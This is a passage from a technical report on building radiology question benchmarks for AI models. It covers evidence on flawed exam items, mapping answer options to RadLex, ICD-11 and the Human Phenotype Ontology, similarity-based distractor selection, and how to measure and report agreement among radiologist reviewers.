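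These results depend heavily on the particular questions, since the study tested each flaw with at most ten pairs of questions. When Pham and colleagues compared questions rather than students, none of the ten flaws had a statistically significant effect on difficulty or discrimination. The students also knew what the study was about and saw the flawed questions in one block, so they may have answered more cautiously than in a real examination.

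### Repairing weak items

Ali and Ruit (2015), in *The Impact of item flaws, testing at low cognitive level*, took 55 items that had performed poorly in first-year medical examinations at the University of North Dakota. They removed writing flaws from 21 items and also revised 14 of these so that students had to apply a fact rather than just recall it. In another 11, they replaced or removed distractors that fewer than 5% of students had chosen. They left the other 23 unchanged and gave all 55 to the following year's students.

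| Group | Average share correct, before and after | Average discrimination, before and after | Items with discrimination of at least 0.2, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws removed (21) | 86%, 85% | 0.05, 0.19 | 0, 10 |
| Unused distractors replaced or removed (11) | 85%, 80% | 0.04, 0.19 | 0, 6 |
| Unchanged (23) | 84%, 83% | 0.05, 0.06 | 0, 0 |

Items in the unchanged group barely improved, which matters because items chosen for poor results tend to look better the next time by luck alone. Ali and Ruit could not fully randomize the groups because the original writers could veto changes. In the first group, it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing flaws and how much from asking a more demanding question.

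Ali and Ruit repaired one question in a way that would also suit an imaging benchmark. The question asked which antioxidant the body makes from cysteine, an amino acid, and the correct answer was glutathione. Hardly anyone chose carnitine, histamine, phosphocreatine or serotonin, so Ali and Ruit replaced them with melatonin, uric acid, vitamin C and vitamin E. All four new distractors are antioxidants, so students can no longer get the answer just by knowing what an antioxidant is.

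*The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* (Rush, Rankin and White, 2016) also found that implausible distractors matter most. The study examined 1,925 questions from a year of veterinary examinations at Kansas State University, 71% of which had at least one flaw. Students correctly answered 95% of the questions with implausible distractors and 80% of the others. Discrimination, measured as the difference in success rate between the top and bottom 27% of students, was 0.09 for questions with implausible distractors and 0.20 for the others. Most other flaws made no clear difference. It is uncertain whether implausible distractors caused these differences, because distractors also tend to look implausible when everyone knows the topic.

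Rush and colleagues found almost the same discrimination for items with three distractors (0.182) as for items with four (0.186), which supports ABR's preference for a few plausible options over a longer list that includes implausible ones.

### Which students lose most

Tarrant and Ware found that flaws hurt strong students more, but more recent research found the reverse. Boston University's *New Study Highlights the Importance of Careful Multiple-Choice Question Construction* (2026) describes research by Marisol Lopez and colleagues, published in *Medical Science Educator*. They gave a physiology test to 31 dental and master's students in Boston and 54 medical students at the University of Central Florida. The number of flaws in a question did not affect its overall difficulty, but flaws hurt low-performing students more, and unclear stems were among the worst flaws. The researchers suggest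 that strong students cope with badly written questions more easily. With only 85 students, from different courses and two universities, the study is weak evidence of the effect's size.

The two findings can both be true, because a cue mainly helps students who don't know the answer, while a confusing stem may mainly hurt students whose knowledge is shaky. A confusing stem is harder to detect with statistics because it widens the gap between strong and weak students, which makes the item appear to discriminate well.

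*Reducing the Number of Distractors in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) reports a randomised study of medical students in which 44% of flawed items met the criterion for a good question, moderate difficulty and adequate discrimination, compared with 30% of unflawed items. The difference is of borderline statistical significance, but it is a reason not to treat good statistics as proof that an item is well written.

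### Flaws in radiology questions and the effect of training

Radiologists write flawed questions about as often as other teachers do. Health Imaging's *Poor marks* describes a study by DiSantis and colleagues of the continuing-education questions in leading radiology journals, which practising doctors answer to earn training credit. According to Montner (2017), the study covered 181 questions from the January 2013 issues of *RadioGraphics*, *Radiology* and the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, and 43% had flaws. General medicine may be no better, as Stagnaro-Green and Downing found at least three flaws in each of 40 such questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The figures differ partly because of how many rules the raters applied and how strictly they applied them.

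Educator training seems to improve question quality. In *Does Educator Training or Experience Affect the Quality of Multiple-Choice Questions?* (Webb, Phuong and Naeger, 2015), two readers checked each of 200 unedited questions for 11 flaws. The questions came from a radiology course for senior medical students.

| Writers (50 questions each) | Questions with a flaw |
|---|---|
| Faculty with training in question writing | 34% |
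| Other faculty | 76% |
| Residents (doctors in specialty training) | 74% |
| Medical students | 88% |

Untrained faculty did no better than the residents, so experience in radiology or teaching was not enough. Training may not have caused the difference, because Webb and colleagues did not assign it at random and people who seek out a course may already write more carefully. Even so, a benchmark builder can't assume that radiologists' questions will be free of flaws. A third of the trained writers' questions still had a flaw, which is a reason to add an editor's check.

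Errors in the answer key appear to be much rarer than flaws of form. *Detection of flawed multiple-choice questions in preclinical medical education* (2025) analysed six years of examinations and found that only 0.6% of items needed correction, most often because they had several correct answers or a wrong key. That figure includes only errors that someone noticed. When Tarrant and colleagues had reviewers read every question in the nursing collection, they found more than one correct answer, or none, in 5.6%.

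### What carries over to AI models

None of these studies tested an AI model, and few of the questions involved images. Downing excluded the six items on one test that asked students to interpret photographs. Only 14 of the 1,925 questions that Rush and colleagues examined used a radiograph or an ultrasound image. The size of an effect in students therefore does not reliably predict its size in a vision-language model, though some of the mechanisms may be the same.

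Cues in the options, such as a long correct answer or a repeated word, are the most likely to affect models as they affect students, because they are in the text that the model receives. Implausible distractors and overlapping options both improve the odds of guessing correctly for any test-taker who can rule some options out. Experiments on models are needed to determine whether a given model uses such cues.

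Confusing flaws added about 12 seconds to an average USMLE question, which could lower a candidate's score on later questions in a timed examination. Models do not get tired from reading, and benchmarks usually present each question separately, so a slow question takes no time from the next. Long or cluttered stems might still mislead a model for other reasons, but the evidence from students does not show whether they do.

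Ambiguity affects models as well as students because it is a property of the question itself. The effect of negative wording on models is harder to predict, because a model may miss the "not", or it may benefit from an obviously false option as the Adelaide students did.

Tarrant and Ware's finding about borderline students has no direct counterpart in a benchmark without a pass mark, where it matters more whether a flaw affects all models equally. If every model gains five points because the correct answers are longer than the other options, the scores are inflated but the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if only some models gain.

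Pham and colleagues' matched pairs of questions would be easier to use with models than with students. The researchers needed two groups of students because a student who has seen one version of a question will remember it when answering the other. A model that starts each question with no memory of the others can answer both versions, so a benchmark builder could measure the effect of each flaw on each model directly.

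## Mapping terms to RadLex, ICD-11 and the Human Phenotype Ontology

An editor can give four answer options the same grammatical form and still miss that two of them name the same condition. Controlled vocabularies help catch these duplicates because they store information about medical terms that software can use. Each entry represents one concept, with an identifier, a preferred name and often synonyms. An ontology also records how entries relate, for example that bacterial pneumonia is a kind of pneumonia.

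For MedRCube, Bao and colleagues used RadLex for findings and anatomy, ICD-11 for diseases, and the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) to find similar diseases to use as distractors. Some of the problems below arise because these vocabularies were designed for radiology reporting, health statistics and genetic diagnosis rather than for writing test questions.

### RadLex

RSNA introduced RadLex about 20 years ago so that radiologists would describe images in the same words. It covers findings, anatomy and imaging techniques, and is free for anyone to use. RSNA says it has more than 75,000 terms. BioPortal's *Radiology Lexicon* (2025), a page in a public repository of biomedical vocabularies, lists 46,900 classes in version 4.3, released on 1 December 2025. Each class is a single concept that can have several names, which probably explains much of the difference.

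RadLex is a tree in which each entry has one parent. A study on the *annotation of figures from the biomedical imaging literature* gives the example of "left lung" (RID1326), whose parent is "lung" (RID1301). The tree is up to 20 levels deep, but one class has 784 direct children, and the tree can't show which of them are most alike.

A bigger obstacle to mapping is that 43,060 of the 46,900 classes (92%) have no definition. When a label could fit two classes, the person or model choosing between them can often compare only their names and positions in the tree.

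RadLex also includes diseases, such as bronchitis, which it lists under "respiratory disorder", so an option found in RadLex isn't necessarily something visible on an image. To catch an item that mixes "consolidation" with "bronchitis", software has to check which branch of the RadLex tree each option comes from.

### ICD-11

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the International Classification of Diseases so that countries can record and count deaths and illnesses in the same way. The eleventh revision took effect on 1 January 2022, according to WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation* (2025). It has two layers, a detailed terminology called the Foundation and a statistical classification that WHO derives from it, as described in *International Classification of Diseases, 11th Revision Mortality and Morbidity Statistics (MMS)* (2026) from the health data standards body HL7. The classification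 has 28 main chapters and about 85,000 entities, by the count in Oxford IHTM's *The ICD-11 Foundation and Linearization*.

A Foundation entity can be a disease, an injury, a sign or a symptom, and it can be as broad as "injury of the arm" or as narrow as a cut on the thumb. It can also have several parents. Oesophageal cancer, for example, belongs under both cancers and diseases of the digestive system. In the statistical classification, each category has only one parent, so that nobody counts the same death twice. The reference guide, WHO's *ICD-11 MMS*, explains that the choice of parent is based on international agreement and past practice.

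In ICD-11, categories that can stand alone have stem codes. The first character of a stem code represents the chapter, so codes for respiratory diseases, in chapter 12, start with C. A final Y usually means "other specified" and a final Z "unspecified". These leftover categories give every case a place in the statistics, but they make poor options in a test. "Unspecified", for example, means that the patient's record lacks detail, which a scan cannot show.

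Extension codes add details such as anatomy and can't come first in a combination. An ampersand joins an extension code to a stem code, and a slash joins two stem codes. WHO calls the combination a cluster. "Left pneumothorax", for example, combines the stem code for pneumothorax with an extension code for the left side. Combinations make the system far larger than its list of categories. WHO's *ICD-11 2026 Release* (2026), which announced the latest version on 16 February 2026, reports more than 6.3 million searchable combinations.

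Software that keeps only the stem code would map "left pneumothorax" and "right pneumothorax" to the same code. In an item that asks which side is affected, these two good options would then look like duplicates.

### The Human Phenotype Ontology

HPO lists abnormalities found in patients and links them to the diseases in which they occur. OBO Foundry's *Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO)*, a page in a directory of biomedical ontologies, gives the example of atrial septal defect, a hole between the upper chambers of the heart. HPO's developers draw on the medical literature and on OMIM, Orphanet and DECIPHER, three databases of genetic or rare disease. A geneticist can enter a child's abnormalities and get back a list of disorders that might explain them.

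*Using GPT-4 to annotate the severity of all phenotypic abnormalities* reports that HPO contains more than 17,500 abnormalities, associated with more than 8,600 diseases. Other counts are higher because they include more kinds of entry. For example, Ontobee's *Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO)* lists 32,772 classes for the 1 September 2026 release, including terms imported from other ontologies.

HPO entries form a graph of "is a kind of" links, as *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* describes. An entry can have several parents, unlike in a simple tree. Many of the abnormalities in HPO, such as an antibody in the blood, never appear on a scan, which matters when a builder uses HPO to choose distractors for an imaging question.

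### From label to entry

The simplest way to map a term is to search the vocabulary for exactly the same text. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Learning from Medical Entity Trees* to organise training data. Their tree has 1,471,361 medical entities, which language models extracted from textbooks and papers. The matching algorithm searches for all the names in a single pass through the text, so a larger vocabulary does not slow it down, and the team processed tens of millions of records in about 20 hours. But exact matching misses new abbreviations and unusual phrases, and it would miss PadChest's "Neumotórax" unless someone had added the Spanish name.

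Mapping by meaning copes better with such variation. It usually takes four steps:

1. An encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers called a vector, processes the name of every entry in the vocabulary.
2. The same encoder processes the source label, and software retrieves the entries with the closest vectors.
3. A language model or a person chooses the best of these candidates, or rejects them all.
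4. A reviewer checks the choice against the entry's definition, its place in the hierarchy and the original data.

Bao and colleagues, for example, retrieved 20 candidates for each term and had a language model choose among them.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies matching numbers and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. Suppose each vector had only two numbers, with "collapsed lung" at (3, 4), "pneumothorax" at (4, 3), "atelectasis" at (7, 24) and "rib fracture" at (5, 0). The similarity of "collapsed lung" to "pneumothorax" is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Its similarity to "atelectasis" is 117 / 125, or about 0.94, and its similarity to "rib fracture" is 15 / 25 = 0.60. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but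 the calculation is the same.

The search works, since it ranks the two sensible candidates above the fracture. But pneumothorax scoring 0.96 and atelectasis 0.94 is no reason to choose pneumothorax, because people use "collapsed lung" for both conditions. Air outside the lung causes the collapse in a pneumothorax, while a blocked airway often causes atelectasis.

"Collapsed lung" can mean pneumothorax or atelectasis, so the builder has to check the source data to find out which the labeller intended. The collection's documentation may define the label, or the radiologist's report may mention air in the pleural space or a blocked bronchus. If the collection has a separate label for pneumothorax, "collapsed lung" probably means atelectasis. If the meaning is still unclear, the builder should drop the image, because a wrong guess could make "pneumothorax" the keyed answer for an image of atelectasis.

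Even when terms are mapped correctly, an item may have two defensible answers. For example, a large pneumothorax compresses the lung beside it, which can cause atelectasis, so either term may be defensible if the item offers both.

WHO expects clinicians coding by hand to follow a similar procedure. Its *Clinician Documentation Hub* describes searching by everyday terms, then confirming the fit against each concept's inclusions, exclusions and clinical description. ICD-11's short descriptions are at most 100 words long and include only what is always true of a condition. A language model that receives these texts along with the names has more information for choosing a match, but the texts still can't clarify what an ambiguous source label meant.

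A language model can also produce a code from memory, without retrieving candidates, but it may invent a code or give the valid code of another disease. Neither mistake is obvious to someone who reads only the code. Retrieval makes invented codes easy to prevent, since software can reject anything outside the candidate list. But if the right entry is missing from that list, a model that has to pick one will pick a wrong one, so the third step should allow it to reject them all.

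Ambiguity is only one way in which a mapping can fail:

| Source term | Chosen entry | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "No pneumothorax" | Pneumothorax | The mapping ignored "no" |
| "Pneumonia" | Bacterial pneumonia | The entry adds a cause that the source did not give |
| "Tension pneumothorax" | Pneumothorax | The entry is true but less specific |
| "Consolidation" | Pneumonia | The entry replaces a finding with a diagnosis |

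A reviewer can catch all four without seeing the image by comparing the source term with the chosen entry. This works only if the builder keeps the source term. If the software overwrites it, the reviewer can't tell from "Bacterial pneumonia" alone that the mapping was wrong.

### Finding overlapping options

After mapping, software can look up each option's ancestors, the entries above it in the hierarchy. Two options overlap if one is an ancestor of the other. For example, "Pneumonia" is an ancestor of "Bacterial pneumonia", so an item that offers both would fail. A four-option item has six pairs to compare, so even a large benchmark takes little time to check.

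Whether software detects overlapping answer options depends on which hierarchy it uses. If the options include oesophageal cancer and "disease of the digestive system", a check against ICD-11's statistical classification could miss the overlap, because that classification lists oesophageal cancer only under cancers. The ICD-11 Foundation lists it under both parents, so it is the better source for this check. A check against RadLex could also miss such overlaps, because each RadLex entry has a single parent.

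Lin and colleagues deliberately removed extra parents from terms in their tree. The tree had placed Klüver-Bucy syndrome, a brain disorder, under both neurological disorders and digestive symptoms. To settle such conflicts, an AI agent looked up definitions and preferred parents based on cause or anatomy to those based on symptoms, and more specific parents to broader ones. Removing the extra parents makes the tree tidier for organising training data, but it also removes links that an overlap check could use.

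Some overlaps do not appear in any hierarchy. "Bacterial pneumonia" names a cause and "lobar pneumonia" names a pattern, in which the disease fills a whole lobe of the lung. Neither is a kind of the other, but one patient can easily have both. The same applies to pneumothorax and pleural effusion. A patient can have several conditions even though WHO describes its categories as mutually exclusive, which only means that each condition has one place in the statistics.

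Missing links between vocabularies are another problem. A question might offer "consolidation" from RadLex and "pneumonia" from ICD-11 as answer options. No "is a kind of" relation connects the two terms, although pneumonia often appears on a radiograph as consolidation. Software can flag the question for mixing findings with diseases, but a clinician then has to decide whether both answers are defensible.

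### Ranking similar diseases

A good distractor is often a disease that resembles the correct one. HPO allows software to look for such diseases by comparing their abnormalities. Simply counting shared abnormalities is crude, because a rare one in common is stronger evidence of resemblance than a common one. Information content corrects for this:

IC(t) = −log p(t)

Here *p*(*t*) is the share of diseases that have abnormality *t* or a more specific form of it. The rarer the abnormality, the higher its information content. With logarithms to base 2, each halving of *p* adds 1. The following table uses invented numbers for a small ontology that covers 1,024 diseases:

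| Entry | Parent | Diseases | p | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any abnormality | None | 1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| Respiratory abnormality | Any abnormality | 256 | 1/4 | 2 |
| Lung abnormality | Respiratory abnormality | 128 | 1/8 | 3 |
| Pleural abnormality | Respiratory abnormality | 64 | 1/16 | 4 |
| Emphysema | Lung abnormality | 32 | 1/32 | 5 |
| Pleural effusion | Pleural abnormality | 32 | 1/32 | 5 |
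| Pneumothorax | Pleural abnormality | 16 | 1/64 | 6 |
| Lung cysts | Lung abnormality | 8 | 1/128 | 7 |

The similarity of two abnormalities is the information content of their most informative shared ancestor, where each entry also counts as its own ancestor. Pneumothorax and pleural effusion share "pleural abnormality", so their similarity is 4. Pneumothorax and lung cysts share only "respiratory abnormality" and the root of the tree, so theirs is 2. The similarity of pneumothorax to itself is 6.

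Software can compare whole diseases by finding the best match for each abnormality of the first disease among those of the second, then averaging the similarity scores. Suppose the correct answer is lymphangioleiomyomatosis, a rare lung disease that mostly affects women, and the ontology links it to lung cysts and pneumothorax. Birt-Hogg-Dubé syndrome, an inherited disorder, can cause both, so it scores (7 + 6) / 2 = 6.5. Alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency, another inherited disorder, causes emphysema (damage to the lung's air sacs). Emphysema has a similarity of 3 to lung cysts and 2 to pneumothorax, so the disease scores 2.5. A skin disease with no respiratory abnormality would score 0.

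Counting only exact matches would have given both alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency and the skin disease a score of zero. Using the hierarchy gives alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency a higher score, because emphysema and lung cysts are both lung abnormalities.

The disease with the highest score is not always the best distractor, though. Birt-Hogg-Dubé syndrome scores the maximum here because it has the same respiratory abnormalities as the correct answer. If the image shows only some cysts and a pneumothorax, both answers may be defensible. An expert might separate them by the shape and position of the cysts, but these short lists leave out such details. Birt-Hogg-Dubé syndrome also causes small growths on the skin, which a doctor could see when examining the patient but not on a chest CT.

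A builder could therefore calculate similarity only from abnormalities that the type of scan can show, then require at least one visible difference between the key and each distractor. HPO can help list the candidates, but a radiologist still has to confirm that the difference is visible on the particular image.

### Accuracy and coverage

Mapping accuracy depends on whether retrieval finds the right entry and whether the model then picks it. If the right entry is among the candidates for 95% of terms, and the model picks it in 90% of those cases, overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%. A better language model can improve the second figure but not the first, so a builder needs to measure them separately.

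Even a low error rate affects many items. If 98% of terms map correctly and errors are independent, all four options will be right in 0.98⁴, or about 92%, of items, leaving about 78 faulty items in every thousand. In practice the errors are not independent, because benchmarks reuse the same source labels. One bad mapping of "collapsed lung" could spoil every item that uses the label. Reuse also makes the problem easier to fix. CheXpert has only 14 labels, so a radiologist could check all their mappings in one sitting. Distractors written by a language model take longer to check because they are more varied.

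Published tests of mapping can be easier than the task a benchmark builder faces. *Generative Models and Sentence Transformers for the Recognition and Normalization* describes a shared task in which research teams mapped the same clinical texts to HPO. The organisers supplied about 17,000 terms, along with a list of 5,000 terms that did not occur in the texts. If all 5,000 were among the 17,000, a system could rule out almost 30% of the candidate terms. A builder with new labels has no such list, so a system that does well on such a test may do worse on a benchmark.

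Even a perfect mapping system can't choose an entry that doesn't exist, so the vocabulary's coverage also matters. In *Refining Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) to enable better phenotype-genotype integration*, Madenidou, Rice and colleagues (2026) measured HPO's coverage in 111 British patients with lupus and related autoimmune diseases. They selected patients whose disease was more likely than usual to have a single-gene cause. The patients' features mapped to 132 different HPO entries, with a median of 13 per patient, but 41 patients (36.9%) had at least one feature with no entry of its own.

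| Missing feature | Patients |
|---|---|
| Anti-chromatin antibody | 37 |
| Tenosynovitis | 12 |
| Autoimmune hepatitis | 4 |
| Shrinking lung syndrome | 2 |
| Scleroderma renal crisis | 1 |

The gap is smaller than the share of patients suggests. The missing features occurred 56 times in total, or only about 4% of all recorded features if the average number per patient was close to the median. Two-thirds of the 56 were the antibody, which is detected with a blood test rather than a scan. The most relevant gap for imaging is tenosynovitis, inflammation of the sheath around a tendon, which ultrasound and MRI can show.

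Madenidou and colleagues used broader entries where they could, such as "hepatitis" for autoimmune hepatitis and "abnormal tendon morphology" for tenosynovitis. These entries are accurate but omit detail that a test question might depend on. A torn tendon also has abnormal morphology, so a question with "abnormal tendon morphology" as its correct answer would not test whether a model can recognise inflammation.

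They also found that HPO listed "pseudoscleroderma" as a synonym for scleroderma, a hardening of the skin, although pseudoscleroderma covers conditions that only resemble it. Mapping software that relies on synonyms would treat the two as the same. HPO linked the scleroderma entry to porphyria, which is not an autoimmune disease, but omitted the autoimmune disease systemic sclerosis.

Six other entries lacked links to diseases known to cause them. Pulmonary embolism, a clot in an artery of the lung, had no link to antiphospholipid syndrome, a disorder that makes blood clot too easily. Nonspecific interstitial pneumonia, a pattern of lung inflammation and scarring, lacked links to three of the autoimmune diseases in the study. Missing links make diseases look less alike than they are, so software that ranks distractors by shared abnormalities could overlook some of the most plausible ones.

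Filling such gaps can make a large difference. Madenidou and colleagues cite a study by Maassen and colleagues of 98 patients with genetically confirmed autoinflammatory diseases. The share of patients whom an algorithm diagnosed correctly rose from 66% to 86% after the relevant HPO entries were corrected and expanded. Madenidou and colleagues also ran genetic analysis software on ten patients with and without HPO terms, and the number of candidate gene variants changed in nine. Because they removed all the terms at once, the result does not show how much the five missing ones matter.

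These studies concern diseases close to HPO's core purpose, but most chest imaging items are about common acquired conditions, such as pneumonia and heart failure, where links to rare genetic disorders are less useful. HPO also covers some common diseases, with annotations for about 4,000 of them according to an older page from the project. Even so, a search for diseases similar to pneumonia may still return inherited disorders that a radiologist would hardly consider in an elderly patient. If these disorders were used as distractors, a test-taker could rule them out because they are rare.

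All these figures measure only whether an entry matches a term, so a matched term can still be wrong for the image. Mapping might even make a wrong label harder to question, because an official code looks authoritative.

### When the vocabularies change

WHO stopped maintaining ICD-10 in 2018, but countries may use it for as long as they need, so hospital data can still contain ICD-10 codes. WHO provides tables that relate ICD-10 to ICD-11 but warns against using them to convert data automatically. Many categories have no exact equivalent because medical knowledge and the structure of the codes have changed. A builder who has the original diagnosis in words should map that instead of the old code.

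HPO grows quickly. *The Human Phenotype Ontology in 2024* reports 2,239 new terms and 49,235 new annotations since the project's previous report. New annotations can change a disease's similarity score even when its own annotations stay the same. In the small ontology above, if 16 more of the 1,024 diseases were linked to pneumothorax, the term's information content would fall from 6 to 5. The score of Birt-Hogg-Dubé syndrome would then fall from 6.5 to 6, so software could choose different distractors for the same image.

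RadLex releases have become less frequent in recent years. BioPortal lists the release before version 4.3 as November 2020. If radiologists began to describe a finding between those two releases, they could have used the term for years before RadLex had an entry for it.

Builders can limit the damage by recording which release of each vocabulary they used and storing the original label next to the chosen entry. ICD-11 makes this easier because every Foundation entity has a permanent web identifier, which keeps details that the statistical category leaves out. With both the label and the identifier, a later reviewer can tell whether two items differ because the findings differ or because the vocabulary changed. The original label also lets builders undo a merger. For example, if an early version of a benchmark mapped "consolidation" to the broader term "lung opacity", builders could separate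 the two if radiologists later wanted to test them individually.

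## How far clinicians agree, and how review panels are set up

Mapping a label to a standard term does not show whether the label is true of the image. Only someone who reads the image can judge that, and qualified readers often differ. The two radiologists who checked public chest X-ray labels for Rafferty and Rajan disagreed on about a fifth of the images, so a benchmark approved by one would have had noticeably different answers from a benchmark approved by the other. The value of one clinician's approval as evidence depends on how often a second clinician, working independently, would give the same answer.

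### Experts tested against the key

Radiologists do not always match the answer key, even on cases that other radiologists chose for having one clear answer. For *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), two board-certified radiologists reviewed cases that colleagues at several institutions had submitted. They kept 50 difficult cases in which the image led to a single diagnosis and excluded any with a long list of plausible alternatives. Four board-certified radiologists then wrote down a diagnosis for each image, earning one point for an exact match with the key and half a point for a partly correct answer. The radiologists averaged 83%, and four trainees averaged 45%.

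The radiologists scored 98% on the 13 MRI cases, 89% on the 13 X-rays and 79% on the 24 CT cases. These figures are only a rough guide, because the groups are small and the scores average to about 87% instead of the reported 83%.

The lost marks could come from mistakes by the four readers or from faults in the answer key. The pattern of wrong answers would help show which. If three of the four radiologists gave the same alternative diagnosis, the key would be suspect, while four different wrong answers would suggest a hard image.

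Faulty answer keys matter more as models improve. GPT-5 scored 30%, the best of the five models that Datta and colleagues tested in August 2025. By November, Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51% (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*). On a second version of the exam, with 200 cases, the most accurate models came close to the radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. If three of 50 answer keys were wrong, they could explain at most three of the 35 errors made by a model that scores 30%, but up to three of the eight errors made by a model that scores 84%.

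### Agreement beyond chance

Reviewers who check finished items usually pass most of them, which makes their agreement look better than it is. Suppose two reviewers each pass 95% of 400 items at random, without reading any. On average, they both pass 361 items (0.95 × 0.95 × 400), both reject one, and split on the other 38, so they agree on 362 of the 400, or 90.5%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

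κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from the reviewers' pass rates. Here it is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so the random reviewers get a kappa of 0. Suppose instead that the reviewers read the items and each still rejects 20, but ten of the rejected items are the same. They both pass 370, both reject ten and disagree on 20, so they agree on 95%. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47. Raw agreement has risen by only 4.5 percentage points, although the number of items that both reject has risen from one to ten.

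A lower rate of raw agreement can therefore be better evidence. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had physicians mark which steps were wrong in written chains of medical reasoning. Independent physicians agreed on 84.7% of 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69. Kappa is higher than in the 95% example because the physicians marked many steps as wrong, so chance agreement was only about 50%.

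Kappa is undefined when both reviewers pass every item. The two radiologists who reviewed 100 pairs from VinDr-CXR-VQA accepted all of them after discussion, so observed and chance agreement were both 100% and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Builders can avoid this problem by reporting how many items both reviewers passed, how many both rejected, and how many only one rejected before any discussion. They could also include items with deliberately wrong answer keys and report how many the reviewers caught.

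### Seventeen radiologists and a thousand chest X-rays

*RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) used the largest recent panel for a benchmark of this kind, with 17 chest radiologists from ten institutions in four countries. One language model had extracted abnormal findings from radiology reports, and another had matched them to 12 labels such as pleural effusion and lung nodule. Three radiologists independently reviewed each of 1,000 images. They saw the image and its proposed labels, but not the report, and chose "Agree All", "Agree Mostly" or "Disagree".

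The clinicians used "Agree Mostly" and "Disagree" so inconsistently that Wei and colleagues merged the two. Kappa for the resulting two-way choice was 0.622, which counts as "substantial" agreement on a widely used scale. Among individual findings, kappa was as high as 0.809 for hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest) but only 0.484 for airspace opacity (a broad term for areas where something other than air fills the lung). Earlier studies had also found low agreement on airspace opacity.

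These figures overstate how well two radiologists agree, because Wei and colleagues compared each radiologist with the majority vote of three, which included that radiologist's own vote. If three readers answered by coin toss, each would match the majority 75% of the time, since a reader is outvoted only when both others choose the opposite answer. With chance agreement at 50%, that gives a kappa of 0.5, whereas comparing two of these readers directly would give a kappa of 0.

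Agreement between pairs of radiologists can be estimated from each radiologist's agreement with the majority. When three readers split, one differs from the majority but two of the three pairs disagree, so pairs disagree twice as often as individuals disagree with the majority. If the radiologists chose "Agree All" about 40% of the time, chance agreement would be 52%, and a kappa of 0.622 would mean that each matched the majority on about 82% of images. Pairs would then have agreed on about 64% of images, giving a kappa of only about 0.25 between two radiologists.

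The figure is so low partly because the task was strict. Most images had two or more proposed labels, and a radiologist who doubted even one could not choose "Agree All". Two radiologists could therefore agree on almost every finding and still rate the whole list differently. Radiologists may agree more often on a benchmark item that asks about one finding, though probably not if that finding is airspace opacity.

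### Ways to set the reference standard

Builders can reduce the effect of individual errors by using several readers. The table compares five methods for 1,000 images and a yes-or-no finding, assuming that each reader is right 90% of the time and that readers' errors are independent.

| Method | Readings needed | Correct keys | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 1,000 | 90% | Nothing reveals the reader's mistakes |
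| Two readers, with an adjudicator when they differ | 2,180 | 97.2% | The adjudicator never sees errors that both readers make |
| Majority of three | 3,000 | 97.2% | With more than two options, all three may differ |
| Consensus meeting of three | 3,000, plus the meeting | Depends on the discussion | A senior or confident reader may sway the rest |
| Pathology or follow-up | Depends on the records | Depends on the test | Available for some patients only, and the image may not show the disease |

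An adjudicator gives the same accuracy as a majority of three because the key is right under either method whenever at least two of the three people are right. The adjudicator reads only the 180 images on which the first two readers differ, which saves 820 readings. But a third reading of every image shows which keys are unanimous, and a builder can publish that information. A consensus meeting may correct errors that would survive a vote, for example when one reader points out a faint line that the others missed. The readers should record their answers before they meet, since agreement after a discussion is weak evidence of how clear the image was.

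Real readers' mistakes are correlated. If a small pneumothorax is invisible on 5% of the images, all three readers will miss it there, so voting can produce correct answer keys for at most 95% of the images. Only outside evidence, such as a CT scan, can correct a mistake that every reader makes.

The correct diagnoses in RadM-Bench, a set of 720 radiology cases, come from several kinds of evidence. Half are English teaching cases, which use the final diagnosis given on the teaching website. The other half are routine cases from a Chinese hospital. According to *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the diagnosis for these came from pathology if doctors had taken a tissue sample. Senior radiologists confirmed conditions that imaging alone can establish, such as an aneurysm. For inflammation, infection and disorders of function,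 the builders relied on images, laboratory results or discharge summaries.

This approach suits each disease, but it leaves some keys more certain than others. Pathology can establish that a lung tumour is an adenocarcinoma even when the scan fits several kinds of cancer, so a key may be correct even if nobody could work it out from the image. A discharge summary may just repeat what the original radiologist wrote. If a builder records the source of each key, users can compare scores on cases with pathology against scores on the rest.

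RadM-Bench also reports a kappa of 0.78 between two radiologists, but this measures their agreement in marking models' answers. In a trial before marking the full set, they graded answers to 50 cases against the reference diagnosis on a scale of 0 to 3. The kappa does not show whether they would have made the same diagnosis from the images.

### What authors should disclose

Two reporting guidelines cover most of what a reader needs to know about a key. The *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (2024) is the result of a survey process with a panel of 73 doctors, AI scientists, editors and statisticians. It recommends the term "reference standard" over "ground truth", because the latter suggests that someone knows the absolute truth. Under CLAIM, authors should report:

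- how they obtained the reference standard, in enough detail for others to repeat it
- why they chose it, and its possible errors and biases
- how many people annotated the images, with their qualifications, training and instructions
- whether software extracted any labels from reports
- how they measured disagreement between annotators, and between one annotator's repeated readings, and how they resolved differences

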